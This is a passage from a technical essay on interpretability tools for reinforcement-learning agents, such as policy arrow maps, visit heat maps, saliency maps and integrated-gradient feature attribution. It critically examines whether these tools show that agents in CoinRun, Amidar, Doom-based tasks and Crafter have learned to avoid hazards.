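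"Avoid" is a loose word here, because the walls of the maze are not hazards in the sense used so far. Mini and colleagues describe the reward as 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Bumping into a wall has no penalty of its own and only wastes time. When an arrow stops pointing into a wall and turns along the corridor, the network may just have become better at finding the cheese. The arrow would look the same if the wall were made of lava, although the agent would have had a much stronger reason to change direction.

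The inference about sight doesn't follow from the timing. A mouse without memory that sees only the eight squares around it could easily learn to turn away from the end of a corridor before it learned to deal with a T-junction, because the two look different even at close range. If the maze had a corridor end at the bottom right and a junction at the middle left, the mouse would learn to avoid the two walls at different times. It could also learn to avoid them at different times if one kind of surroundings came up more often in training.

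What a short-sighted mouse can't do is act differently in two places that look the same to it. If o(s) is what it sees from square s, then at any one moment in training

o(s₁) = o(s₂) ⟹ π(a|s₁) = π(a|s₂) for every action a

To show that the agent sees beyond its immediate surroundings, the post would have to point to two squares in the same frame with identical surroundings but different arrows. The map may well contain such a pair. A more direct test would be to change something in a far corner of the maze, such as the cheese's position, and check whether the arrow beside the mouse changes.

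The conclusion is still true. The network receives an image of the entire maze, which the post says was already known. The example is still useful because the same reasoning could easily lead to a false conclusion about an agent whose inputs nobody had checked.

According to a comment on *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, the maze in the picture was not one of the training levels, so the network could not have memorised it. But the picture shows one maze and apparently one training run, and the arrows might turn in a different order in another maze or run.

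### Ignoring an object and avoiding it

Mini and colleagues used arrow maps in a more controlled way, drawing them before and after they changed the network. They studied one of the same maze networks, which had been trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right anyway.

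Their change was to subtract a "cheese vector" from the network's activations. To compute the vector, they ran the network on a maze with the mouse at the start, ran it again on the same maze without the cheese, and recorded the activations about halfway through the network each time. The vector is the difference between the two recordings, a list of 32,768 numbers. They subtracted it every time the network ran, wherever the mouse was in the maze.

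One map shows the original policy, another shows the policy after the subtraction, and a third shows the original arrows subtracted from the new ones. In the example maze, the original arrows near the cheese lead to it, but after the subtraction they run past it towards the right-hand side of the maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top right split fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

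On the map of differences, the arrows near the cheese point away from it. An arrow that used to point at the cheese and now points somewhere else gives a difference that points away, even if the mouse has merely stopped responding to the cheese. Anyone who saw only this map could therefore reasonably, but perhaps wrongly, think that the network now avoids cheese.

Another map can separate the two explanations. It shows the unmodified network in the same maze with the cheese taken out. Suppose the cheese is to the left of some square and the top right corner lies to the right, and that the horizontal part of the arrow, π(right) − π(left), takes these values:

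| Situation | If the mouse ignores the cheese | If the mouse avoids the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, cheese present | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Changed network, cheese present | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Original network, cheese removed | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Changed minus original, cheese present | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Changed with cheese minus original without | 0 | +0.3 |

The last row distinguishes the two columns, whereas the fourth is positive in both. A mouse that ignores the cheese should act as if it weren't there, while one that avoids the cheese should turn away more than it would in an empty maze. Mini and colleagues made this comparison and found that the two maps were practically identical in some mazes and slightly different in others. They conclude that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese at that location. Adding the vector instead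 had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese. This fits their explanation, since a network that already detects the cheese may gain nothing from a stronger signal.

The method carries over to hazards with little change. A researcher could draw the map of a CoinRun level twice, once with a saw and once with the saw deleted, keeping the character's velocity and the enemies' positions the same. If the two maps are the same, the policy ignores the saw, even if its arrows look safe. If the arrows in front of the saw change so that the character is less likely to run into it, the policy is responding to the saw in the sense defined earlier. The map would need a separate arrow for each action, because a single averaged arrow would shrink to nothing if the policy changed from "forward" to "left or right with equal probability".

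A map of one level would not be enough to judge whether an agent has learned to avoid saws, because its response could vary with the layout. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the paths part. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The mouse's choice therefore depends partly on the layout, and the same network produces some maps in which the arrows converge on the cheese and others in which they go past it.

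### Where an agent went

Some maps that look like policy maps show where the agent went rather than which action it chose. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a set of safety tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees the scene in the first person. The software records the places the agent visited during the latest 1,000 episodes and shows them as a heat map over a plan of the level. For Remedy Rush, a task in which the agent collects health items and should avoid poison, the paper describes five stages of training: the agent wanders at random, grabs items recklessly, hardly moves, becomes bolder again, and finally collects plenty of items while keeping its safety costs within the limit.

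A visit map shows where the agent has been, but not what it would do in places it has never visited. A cold patch around a hazard is therefore compatible with every explanation for low contact given earlier. A policy map does cover unvisited places, but the network has had little or no training there, and an alarming arrow in a corner that the agent never reaches may not matter.

In Volcanic Venture, the lava task in *HASARD*, a visit map can be hard to interpret even where it shows many visits. The agent jumps between platforms to collect items and incurs a cost while it stands on lava. A map drawn from above doesn't show whether the agent jumped over a patch of lava or stood on it. From the second difficulty level on, the platform layout also changes at set intervals, so a frequently visited spot may have been solid ground on some visits and lava on others.

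In Precipice Plunge, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave, and the cost comes from injuries in long falls. It can descend safely by a staircase or unsafely by leaping. A top-down map doesn't show the height of the drop, which is the hazard here, so a careful descent and a reckless one could leave similar traces if they passed over the same part of the cave.

For these tasks, the recorded costs are better evidence of contact with hazards than any heat map. On the hardest level of the lava task, Tomilin and colleagues report an average cost of 347.77 for an agent trained without regard to cost and 14.76 for one that treated costs as negative rewards. However, an agent can also get a low cost by barely doing the task. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, treating costs as negative rewards cut the average cost from 68.27 to 0.02, but it also cut the reward from 53.16 to 0.01, because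 the agent avoided the poison by collecting almost nothing.

Visit maps and policy maps are most useful together. Let μ(s) be the share of all time steps that the agent spends in state s, which is what a visit map estimates if its squares capture the full state. Let H(s) be the set of actions that lead from s into the hazard. If moves always work as intended, the expected number of contacts per time step is

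Σₛ μ(s) Σ_{a ∈ H(s)} π(a|s)

If an agent spends 1 per cent of its steps on squares beside lava, and has a 0.025 probability of moving into the lava on each of those steps, it will touch the lava about once in 4,000 steps. A square where the policy always moves into the lava causes no contacts if the agent never reaches it, but it will if a different starting position leads the agent there.

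## Saliency maps over what the agent sees

Policy maps and visit maps are awkward to draw for CoinRun, but a saliency map can be drawn from a single observation. Brightness on the map means something different under each saliency method. A bright enemy doesn't quite mean, under any of them, that the agent is watching the enemy in order to avoid it, although people tend to conclude this.

### Gradients

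The simplest saliency map shows how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe the calculation for an agent that outputs Q-values. Close to the observed image s₀, the Q-value of an action a is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

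The list w contains one slope for each pixel, and pixels with steeper slopes are brighter on the map.

If an enemy is bright on this map, a small change in its colour would noticeably alter the estimated return. Removing the enemy might not, because the slopes only hold for small changes. Conversely, suppose a signal inside the network rises from 0 to 1 as a shape comes to resemble a saw, then stays at 1. The slope is zero for an unmistakable saw, so the saw is dark on the map, even though deleting it would return the signal to 0.

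In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues found gradient maps generally poor because changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something that doesn't look like a real frame of the game.

Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works on the channels of a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. As Saulières explains, it weights each channel by its importance, adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero. A saw that lowers the value estimate can produce negative totals and therefore stay dark on a map of the value function, while the same saw is bright on a map of the score for jumping.

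### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the image and measure how much the output changes. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a round mask whose values are highest at its centre and fade towards 0 around it. I′ is therefore the current frame blurred around one point.

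The researchers run the network on both frames. If z is the list of action scores before softmax and V is the value estimate, the saliency of that point is

S_π = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖² for the policy

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))² for the value function

The double bars mean that each score's change is squared and the squares are added up. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies for each of their 80-by-80 frames. They then stretch the results over the screen, usually colouring the policy's saliency blue and the value function's red. This separation helps in judging avoidance, because an enemy highlighted only in red affects the agent's estimate of future reward but not its choice of action.

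An enemy highlighted in blue affects the action scores, but squaring removes the direction of the effect. Suppose that blurring a saw lowers the score for jumping from 3 to 1 and doesn't change the other scores. The saliency is ½ × 2² = 2. If blurring the saw raises the score from 3 to 5, the saliency is also 2. The maps are identical, even though the saw encourages jumping in the first case and discourages it in the second, which could well be fatal.

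The saw can even be bright on the map when it has no effect on the policy. If blurring it raises all nine of CoinRun's action scores by 1, the saliency is ½ × 9 = 4.5, more than twice as high as before. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the action probabilities stay the same.

Dark areas are no easier to interpret. Blurring the middle of a wide, evenly coloured pool of lava hardly changes it, so the lava may be dark except at its edges whether or not the agent has learned to avoid it. An object the agent relies on can also appear dark because Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, and their agents carry information over from earlier ones. Their agent for the tennis-like game Pong won over 95 per cent of the time, yet as the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was bright and the ball was dark. They attribute the ball's darkness to its predictable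 movement.

### Masking a whole object

Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their program finds each one by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until the two match. It then paints over the object with the background colour, which gives a new image sₒ, and calculates

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

This keeps the sign. A negative w means the Q-value rises when the object disappears, so the object's presence lowers the network's estimate of the agent's future reward. That is closer to what people want to know about an enemy, but it concerns only one action, normally the one the agent chose.

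This can hide the very hazard that determined the choice. Take the earlier example in which jumping in front of a saw has a Q-value of 0.95 and walking on has 0.05. Suppose that with the saw masked, jumping is still worth 0.95 but walking is worth 0.96:

| Action | Saw present | Saw masked | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Walk on | 0.05 | 0.96 | −0.91 |

The agent jumps only because of the saw, but a map for jumping gives the saw no saliency. A map for continuing to walk would show the saw clearly. If masking the saw raised both Q-values by 0.3, the saw would be salient for both actions but would not affect which one the agent picked.

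Iyer and colleagues tested whether these maps help people understand an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Forty participants watched clips and predicted the next move, half with ordinary screenshots and half with object maps. The map group was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, not a significant difference. The maps helped in some situations. In one clip, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would carry on down towards dots. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

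### Attention weights

Some networks contain an attention layer, which gives every position in the image a weight αᵢ and passes on the weighted sum

c = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

Here vᵢ is the network's internal description of position i. The weights can serve directly as a heat map. However, Zuo, Khan and colleagues point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that designers have to train the attention layer along with the agent, so this method can't explain an agent that was trained without one.

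A bright enemy on an attention map means that the description of its position has a large weight in the sum. The map doesn't show whether later layers use that description to choose an action, to estimate the value, or not at all. One claim about a Space Invaders agent was that it placed "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship and moved away when a bullet crossed one. That may be right, but the weights would look the same if the agent moved for some other reason at about the same time.

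### Hints and ghosts

Saliency maps can find what an agent depends on, at least when the dependence is strong and confined to one place. Greydanus and colleagues showed this with agents they had trained to rely on a known cue. They encoded an expert agent's preferred action in a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints, so they had to use the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

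They also showed videos of both kinds to 31 students. Without the maps, 48.4 per cent thought the agent relying on hints had the more robust strategy and 35.5 per cent chose the control agent. With the maps, the figures were 25.8 and 58.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a shortcut, though it's easier to find a few special pixels than to work out how an agent responds to an enemy.

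The same researchers found that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were sensitive to the corridors Pac-Man had already cleared but not to the ghosts. They concluded that the agents failed to avoid ghosts because of this, and then noticed that being caught gave a reward of zero rather than a penalty.

The lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation, since falling into lava in CoinRun has no penalty either. Being caught still matters if the agent loses later points as a result. But these agents used a discount rate of 0.99, so a point 500 steps away counts for about 0.7 per cent of an immediate one. An agent with lives to spare may therefore have had little reason to run from ghosts. The agents' poor play fits this reading. A direct test would have been to move a ghost into Pac-Man's path and check whether the action probabilities changed.

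Greydanus recalls in a blog post that before looking at the maps, the team guessed what its three strongest agents were doing and was wrong about all three. He also argues that explaining these agents will take several tools, partly because they have memory.

### The claims people make from them

Atrey and colleagues took their 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Twenty-one of the claims rested on gradient maps, 11 on blurring, nine on attention and five on object maps. All 46 were based on reading bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour.

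Of the three claims backed by further experiments, two came from a paper about agents that seemed to have memorised their games. The researchers put an extra pellet beside Pac-Man's usual route, and the agent passed without collecting it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of spaceships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left. The third claim was Rupprecht and colleagues' finding about suffocation in Seaquest.

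Roughly ten of the 46 claims are about dodging cars, ghosts, bullets or other enemies, and the survey lists no experiment for any of them. One of these claims is that an agent in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, "correctly ignores" distant cars in favour of more dangerous ones nearby. The word "correctly" implies that the agent ignored the distant cars because they were harmless.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. They distinguish three classes of intervention according to what changes:

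| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes by accident | Teleporting the agent elsewhere |

Gradient and blur maps rely on distortions. The game never produces a half-blurred enemy, so the network's reaction to one may not show much about how it would react if the enemy were gone. Masking can come closer to a change in the game, because the masked frame may look like a real one. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem by using ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the game state directly and let the game draw the new frame. They trained one type of actor-critic agent on Breakout and Amidar and made gradient,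 blur and object maps of the altered games.

### A tunnel and a score

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Tunnels are often bright on saliency maps, which has led people to think that agents learn to aim at them. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole wall shifts sideways.

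The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location. This counts against a general ability to recognise tunnels, although the agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall. The experiment didn't test aiming, because it measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball.

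Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character, so Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used it as a guide to follow familiar paths. They changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
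- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, typically because it died early. However, the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern, so similar maps can accompany quite different behaviour.

Atrey and colleagues also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For object maps the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. They describe all but one as insignificant, but by the p-values in their table, three of the four are significant. The correlations are still weak, since even the largest accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from the method, which set saliency to zero after each death.

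The early deaths are perhaps the most interesting result for studying avoidance, because the score on the screen has no effect on the enemies. An agent that simply watched for enemies and moved away should have survived as well as before. Amidar is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same score at the same point on the board. As Atrey and colleagues suggest, the agent could therefore have used the score to look up its next move. It would then have stayed alive partly by following a memorised route that happened to miss the enemies.

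This is an inference, and there are other explanations. An unfamiliar score may have disrupted the whole network, including a good response to enemies. Atrey and colleagues single out resetting and randomising the score as damaging performance, but an agent that only looked up its moves from the score should have done just as badly when the score was frozen. A better test would leave the score alone and change the enemies' paths, because an agent following a memorised route would walk into the enemies.

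### Enemies near and far

The test most relevant to hazards also used Amidar. Atrey and colleagues had the impression from watching the maps that enemies close to the player were more salient. From this they hypothesised that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided colliding with them.

They first recorded 1,000 frames of a single episode. For each of the five enemies they measured its object saliency and its distance from the player, counted as horizontal plus vertical distance. They then intervened by moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away at each step and measuring the saliency again. If nearby enemies are more salient, saliency should fall as distance rises, so the slopes and correlations should be negative. These were the results:

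| Enemy | r, observed | r, enemy moved | Slope, observed | Slope, enemy moved | p, observed | p, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | 0.004 | −0.008 | 0.00016 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.008 | −0.011 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | 0.001 | −0.033 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

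The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the true correlation were zero.

The observed correlations between saliency and distance are statistically significant for enemies 3 and 4, so Atrey and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is clearly no correlation. However, the two correlations have opposite signs, and only the one for enemy 4 fits the hypothesis. Both are also small, with distance accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in saliency for enemy 3 and 8 per cent for enemy 4. The p-values may be too low, because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them contain much less information than 1,000 independent measurements.

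The row for enemy 2 looks wrong. A correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below enemy 4's, not 0.35. A correlation of −0.0298 would give about 0.35, so somebody probably dropped a zero.

The other kinds of map give less support to the claim of no correlation. With blurring, all five observed correlations are negative and significant, ranging from −0.191 to −0.320. With gradients, four of the five are negative and significant. The impression that nearby enemies were brighter therefore had some basis, at least for this episode.

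Moving the enemies is the better test of cause, and it gives only weak evidence for a link. None of the object-map correlations is significant, and with blurring only enemy 1 has a significant correlation in the expected direction (r = −0.126). But the table's figures for enemies 2 to 5 imply only about 100 to 160 measurements each, which could be too few to detect a correlation of 0.15. For gradient maps, every slope, correlation and p-value after the intervention is exactly zero. A regression with no effect gives a high p-value, so these zeros look more like a failed calculation than a finding.

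The experiment makes a strong causal link between distance and saliency unlikely for this agent. It doesn't show that the agent failed to learn to avoid enemies, because nobody measured whether the agent turned away when an enemy came near or how often enemies caught it.

An agent could avoid enemies very well without any such link. Enemies in Amidar move along passages, so one that is close in a straight line may have a long route to the agent, while a more distant one in the same passage may reach it sooner. The agent might also respond equally to enemies at all distances. Object saliency can even be zero for an enemy that the agent is dodging, as with the saw in the table of Q-values above.

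Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the agent avoids enemies, because a nearby enemy could lower the estimated return of every action equally. Atrey and colleagues could have used the same software to test the agent's response directly, by placing an enemy in the next square and comparing the probability of the agent moving into that square with and without the enemy.

### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

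People still infer avoidance from saliency without such a test. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a Deep Q-Network to steer a simulated aircraft across a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles lies in the middle, directly between the start and the target. At each step the agent can turn 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading. The agent loses 200 points if it enters the zone.

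The network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Each input's saliency is the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to that input, scaled and drawn as a bar. In a sample episode, the aircraft curved round the zone and reached the target. The bars for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the boundary. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret the peak as heightened awareness of the zone and say that safety considerations heavily influenced the agent's decisions then.

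The bars can't support this, because the zone is always in the same place. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the centre coordinates x and y by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds a constant b. Since both coordinates are always 20, the result is always 20w₁ + 20w₂ + b, and the network can't learn what a different centre would mean. The gradient still measures how the Q-value would change if the centre moved slightly. It varies with the aircraft's position, so the bars can rise and fall during the flight even if the agent doesn't use the zone's location.

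The flight itself is better evidence. A straight line to the target would have crossed the zone, so the agent had evidently learned a detour. But it could have learned the detour from its own coordinates alone, like the cliff-walking agents. Moving the zone a few miles to one side would show whether the aircraft adjusts its course, but Mehmeti and colleagues report no such test.

### Five agents in CoinRun

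Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared saliency maps for five kinds of agent in CoinRun: a Deep Q-Network, an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, and three that also earned rewards for curiosity. One of these three, ICM, gets extra reward when it fails to predict what happens next. Each agent trained for a million steps on ten levels. Pandey made maps at five points in training, using Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. The second method divides the output score among the units of the previous layer and repeats this back to the pixels, keeping the total the same.

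According to Pandey, the ICM agent's maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectible items, while the Deep Q-Network's remained diffuse. The measurements do not fit this description very well, since Grad-CAM highlighted 37.6 per cent of the image for ICM, the most of any agent, and 28.1 per cent for the Deep Q-Network, the least.

Bright platform edges in Pandey's saliency maps are not enough to show that the agent has learned to avoid chasms, though a reader could easily take them that way. Pandey makes no claim about hazards, and the study contains no intervention that would support one. With only ten training levels, the agent might equally have learned to recognise particular edges as landmarks on a memorised route. Removing the chasm beyond an edge and seeing whether the agent still jumps would help to decide between the two explanations.

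### Measuring saliency across training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put much more effort into testing their interpretations. "Attention" in their title means saliency, mostly computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, and not the weights of an attention layer. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of images and repeat this throughout training. Because the images stay the same, any change must come from the network and not from, say, the sharp edges of an object.

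In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the saliency in agents trained with two Q-learning methods, and about 20 per cent in agents trained with two actor-critic methods. To test whether the Q-learning agents depended more on the bricks, Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour. The Q-learning agents lost nearly all their reward at times during training, while the actor-critic agents did about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

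They also made a version of Pong with two balls and gave 20 trained agents 100 trials each in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had been more salient, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. These tests connect saliency to behaviour far more convincingly than a heat map alone. Beylier and colleagues state that saliency profiles cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature.

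However, their tests didn't cover hazards. They measured the saliency of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man but didn't move or remove any to see whether the agents avoided them. For the actor-critic agents, they calculated saliency from a layer that the policy and the value function share, so a salient ghost could have affected only the value estimate.

### Removing the piranha plant

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate network, VisionMask, to draw a saliency map for each action an agent could take. In one frame of Super Mario Bros., the agent moved left and the map highlighted a piranha plant, a hazard that comes up out of pipes. A person would say that Mario was moving left to avoid the plant. To check this interpretation, the researchers removed the plant from the image, and the agent jumped right instead of moving left.

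Most of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey lacked this kind of evidence. In that frame, the plant changed the agent's action, apparently in a way that made contact less likely. But this is a single frame that the researchers chose as an illustration, and the agent's response to the plant could depend on the pipe, the background or Mario's position. Repeating the removal over many frames and recording all the action probabilities would show how general the response was.

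Zuo and colleagues also compared VisionMask with older methods. They kept only the parts of the image that each map highlighted, replaced the rest with background, and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. In Super Mario Bros. it did so 95.9 per cent of the time with VisionMask and 16.9 per cent with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The gap was much smaller in a driving simulator, where the figures were 98.1 and 92.7 per cent. VisionMask had an advantage because its training rewards it for highlighting regions that are enough to reproduce the action, whereas blurring only measures the effect of one patch at a time. Still, the low figure for Mario suggests that a blur map can leave out much of what an agent needs to choose its action.

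They also asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agents' decisions, and over 89 per cent found them helpful. People can find a map helpful and still be unable to predict what the agent will do. Iyer and colleagues' experiment measured prediction, and people with object maps did no better overall than people with screenshots.

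## Internal features that respond to hazards

A saliency map may show that an agent's output depends on the pixels of a saw, but it doesn't show whether the network distinguishes saws from boxes or platforms. Finding that out requires examining the layers between the image and the output. "Understanding RL Vision" (2020) describes features in the third convolutional layer of a CoinRun agent that seemed to detect saws, enemies and coins. The researchers then removed two of these features from the network and counted the agent's collisions, so their visualisations can be compared with its behaviour.

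### Dividing the value estimate among activations

The researchers calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the value estimate. If V(x) is the value estimate of an image x, A(x) is the third layer's activations, and F is everything the network does after that layer to compute the value estimate, then V(x) = F(A(x)).

The obvious way to measure a contribution is to multiply each activation by its gradient. Like a gradient saliency map, this can miss a saw if the network's response has levelled off. Suppose that a single activation a measures how much something looks like a saw, and that

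F(a) = 0.9 − 0.3 × min(a, 1)

When a = 2, the value estimate is 0.6 and its gradient is zero. The saw therefore gets zero attribution, even though it lowered the estimate by 0.3.

The researchers used a method named integrated gradients instead. It turns up all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one along the way. If a now stands for the whole list A(x), the attribution of activation aᵢ is

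attributionᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

At α = 0 every activation is off, and at α = 1 each has its actual value. In the example, the gradient is −0.3 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second half. The average is −0.15, and multiplying it by 2 gives −0.3, which is how much the saw changed the estimate.

The attributions add up to a fixed total. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes as α increases is

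dF(αa)/dα = Σᵢ aᵢ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(a) − F(0), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. Since F(a) is V(x),

Σᵢ attributionᵢ = V(x) − F(0)

F(0) is the value estimate with the whole layer switched off. The researchers say it is of the same order as the average value estimate, which makes it a reasonable baseline. They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient over ten values of α, so the sum is also approximate.

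A saw's attribution can differ from the effect of deleting the saw. Suppose F = 0.9 − 0.3 × saw × edge, so the estimate falls only when a saw and a platform edge are both in view. If both activations are 1, each gets an attribution of −0.15, but deleting the saw alone would raise the estimate by 0.3.

### From 32 channels to a few labelled features

The third layer has 32 channels at every position in its grid, so a single frame produces far too many attributions to look at one by one. The researchers condensed them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They took a few thousand observations from recorded play, spaced well apart, and calculated the attributions for each. They put the results into a matrix M with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. The method then finds two smaller matrices, with no negative numbers in either, whose product is close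 to M:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a feature, defined by how much of each channel it includes. W contains the strength of each feature at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first split each row of attributions into a positive and a negative part. For example, (0.1, −0.2) becomes (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2). Most of the resulting features were close to single channels, so the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most.

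The same factorisation works on the activations themselves, but the researchers found that attributions gave more useful features when they wanted only a few. A large attribution means that the activation affects the value estimate, which may not be true of a large activation. However, using attributions to study avoidance could miss a channel that makes the agent jump but barely affects the value estimate.

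The researchers labelled each feature by hand after looking at its dataset examples, which they cropped to the patch of each observation where the feature was strongest. One of their displays has four features, each in its own colour, labelled "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". It lays the positive attributions over one copy of the game frame and the negative ones over another, so a viewer can see, for instance, a red patch over a saw in the negative copy.

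The patches make the attribution look more spread out than it is. In one frame, the ten strongest combinations of position and channel made up over 80 per cent of the total attribution. The researchers smoothed the attributions over neighbouring positions so that the size of a patch would indicate its strength, but this made its location less precise.

A label may also describe only part of what a feature does. The researchers made a second set of dataset examples by finding, for each position on the screen, the observation that activated the feature most strongly there. The coin feature responded to coins on the right of the screen and also to the velocity square in the top left corner when it was white, which means the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the feature can detect both without interference.

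### Bad news and avoiding actions

The value estimate in CoinRun is roughly the agent's chance of getting the coin, so the researchers call positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news". A saw with negative attribution lowers that estimate.

The saw may still not affect what the agent does, because the agent picks its action using the nine action scores, not the value estimate. The picture would look the same even if the saw made the agent run straight ahead.

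A researcher can apply integrated gradients to the policy as easily as to the value estimate. To study jumping, they could attribute the difference between two action scores, such as the score for jumping right minus the score for walking right. A positive attribution for the saw would then mean that the saw raises the jumping score relative to the walking score, compared with the baseline. This would come closer to showing that the agent avoids the saw, but would still need testing against its behaviour.

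An agent can enter a hazard even when its value estimate is low, as Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) found in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points whenever its health changes. Running out of food, water or energy gradually drains its health. Lava ends the episode at once, without a penalty.

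The value function contained a good deal of information about the game. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe, and made versions that lacked the diamond, the pickaxe or both. The value estimate was highest with both present in 95.61 per cent of cases. Yet 69.0 per cent of the 10,000 episodes they recorded ended with the agent entering lava. Just before it did, the value estimate was negative in 71.84 per cent of these cases, and food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2 per cent.

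The rewards help explain this behaviour. If the agent expects a return of −0.3 from carrying on and 0 from stepping into lava, lava is the better choice. In CoinRun, by contrast, the return can never be negative, so dying can't be better than carrying on. Naderi and colleagues report that another agent, trained with a 2-point penalty for dying, did not end its episodes by stepping into lava and collected more diamonds.

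The negative estimates probably reflected hunger and thirst rather than the lava. Replacing the lava with grass in the same states would show whether the lava raised or lowered the value estimate. In more than a quarter of cases the estimate was not negative, so some of these deaths may have been accidents or the result of poor estimates. Each version of the reward had only one training run. Still, the example shows that a viewer needs to know the rewards before treating a low value as a sign of caution.

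### Labels and signs that mislead

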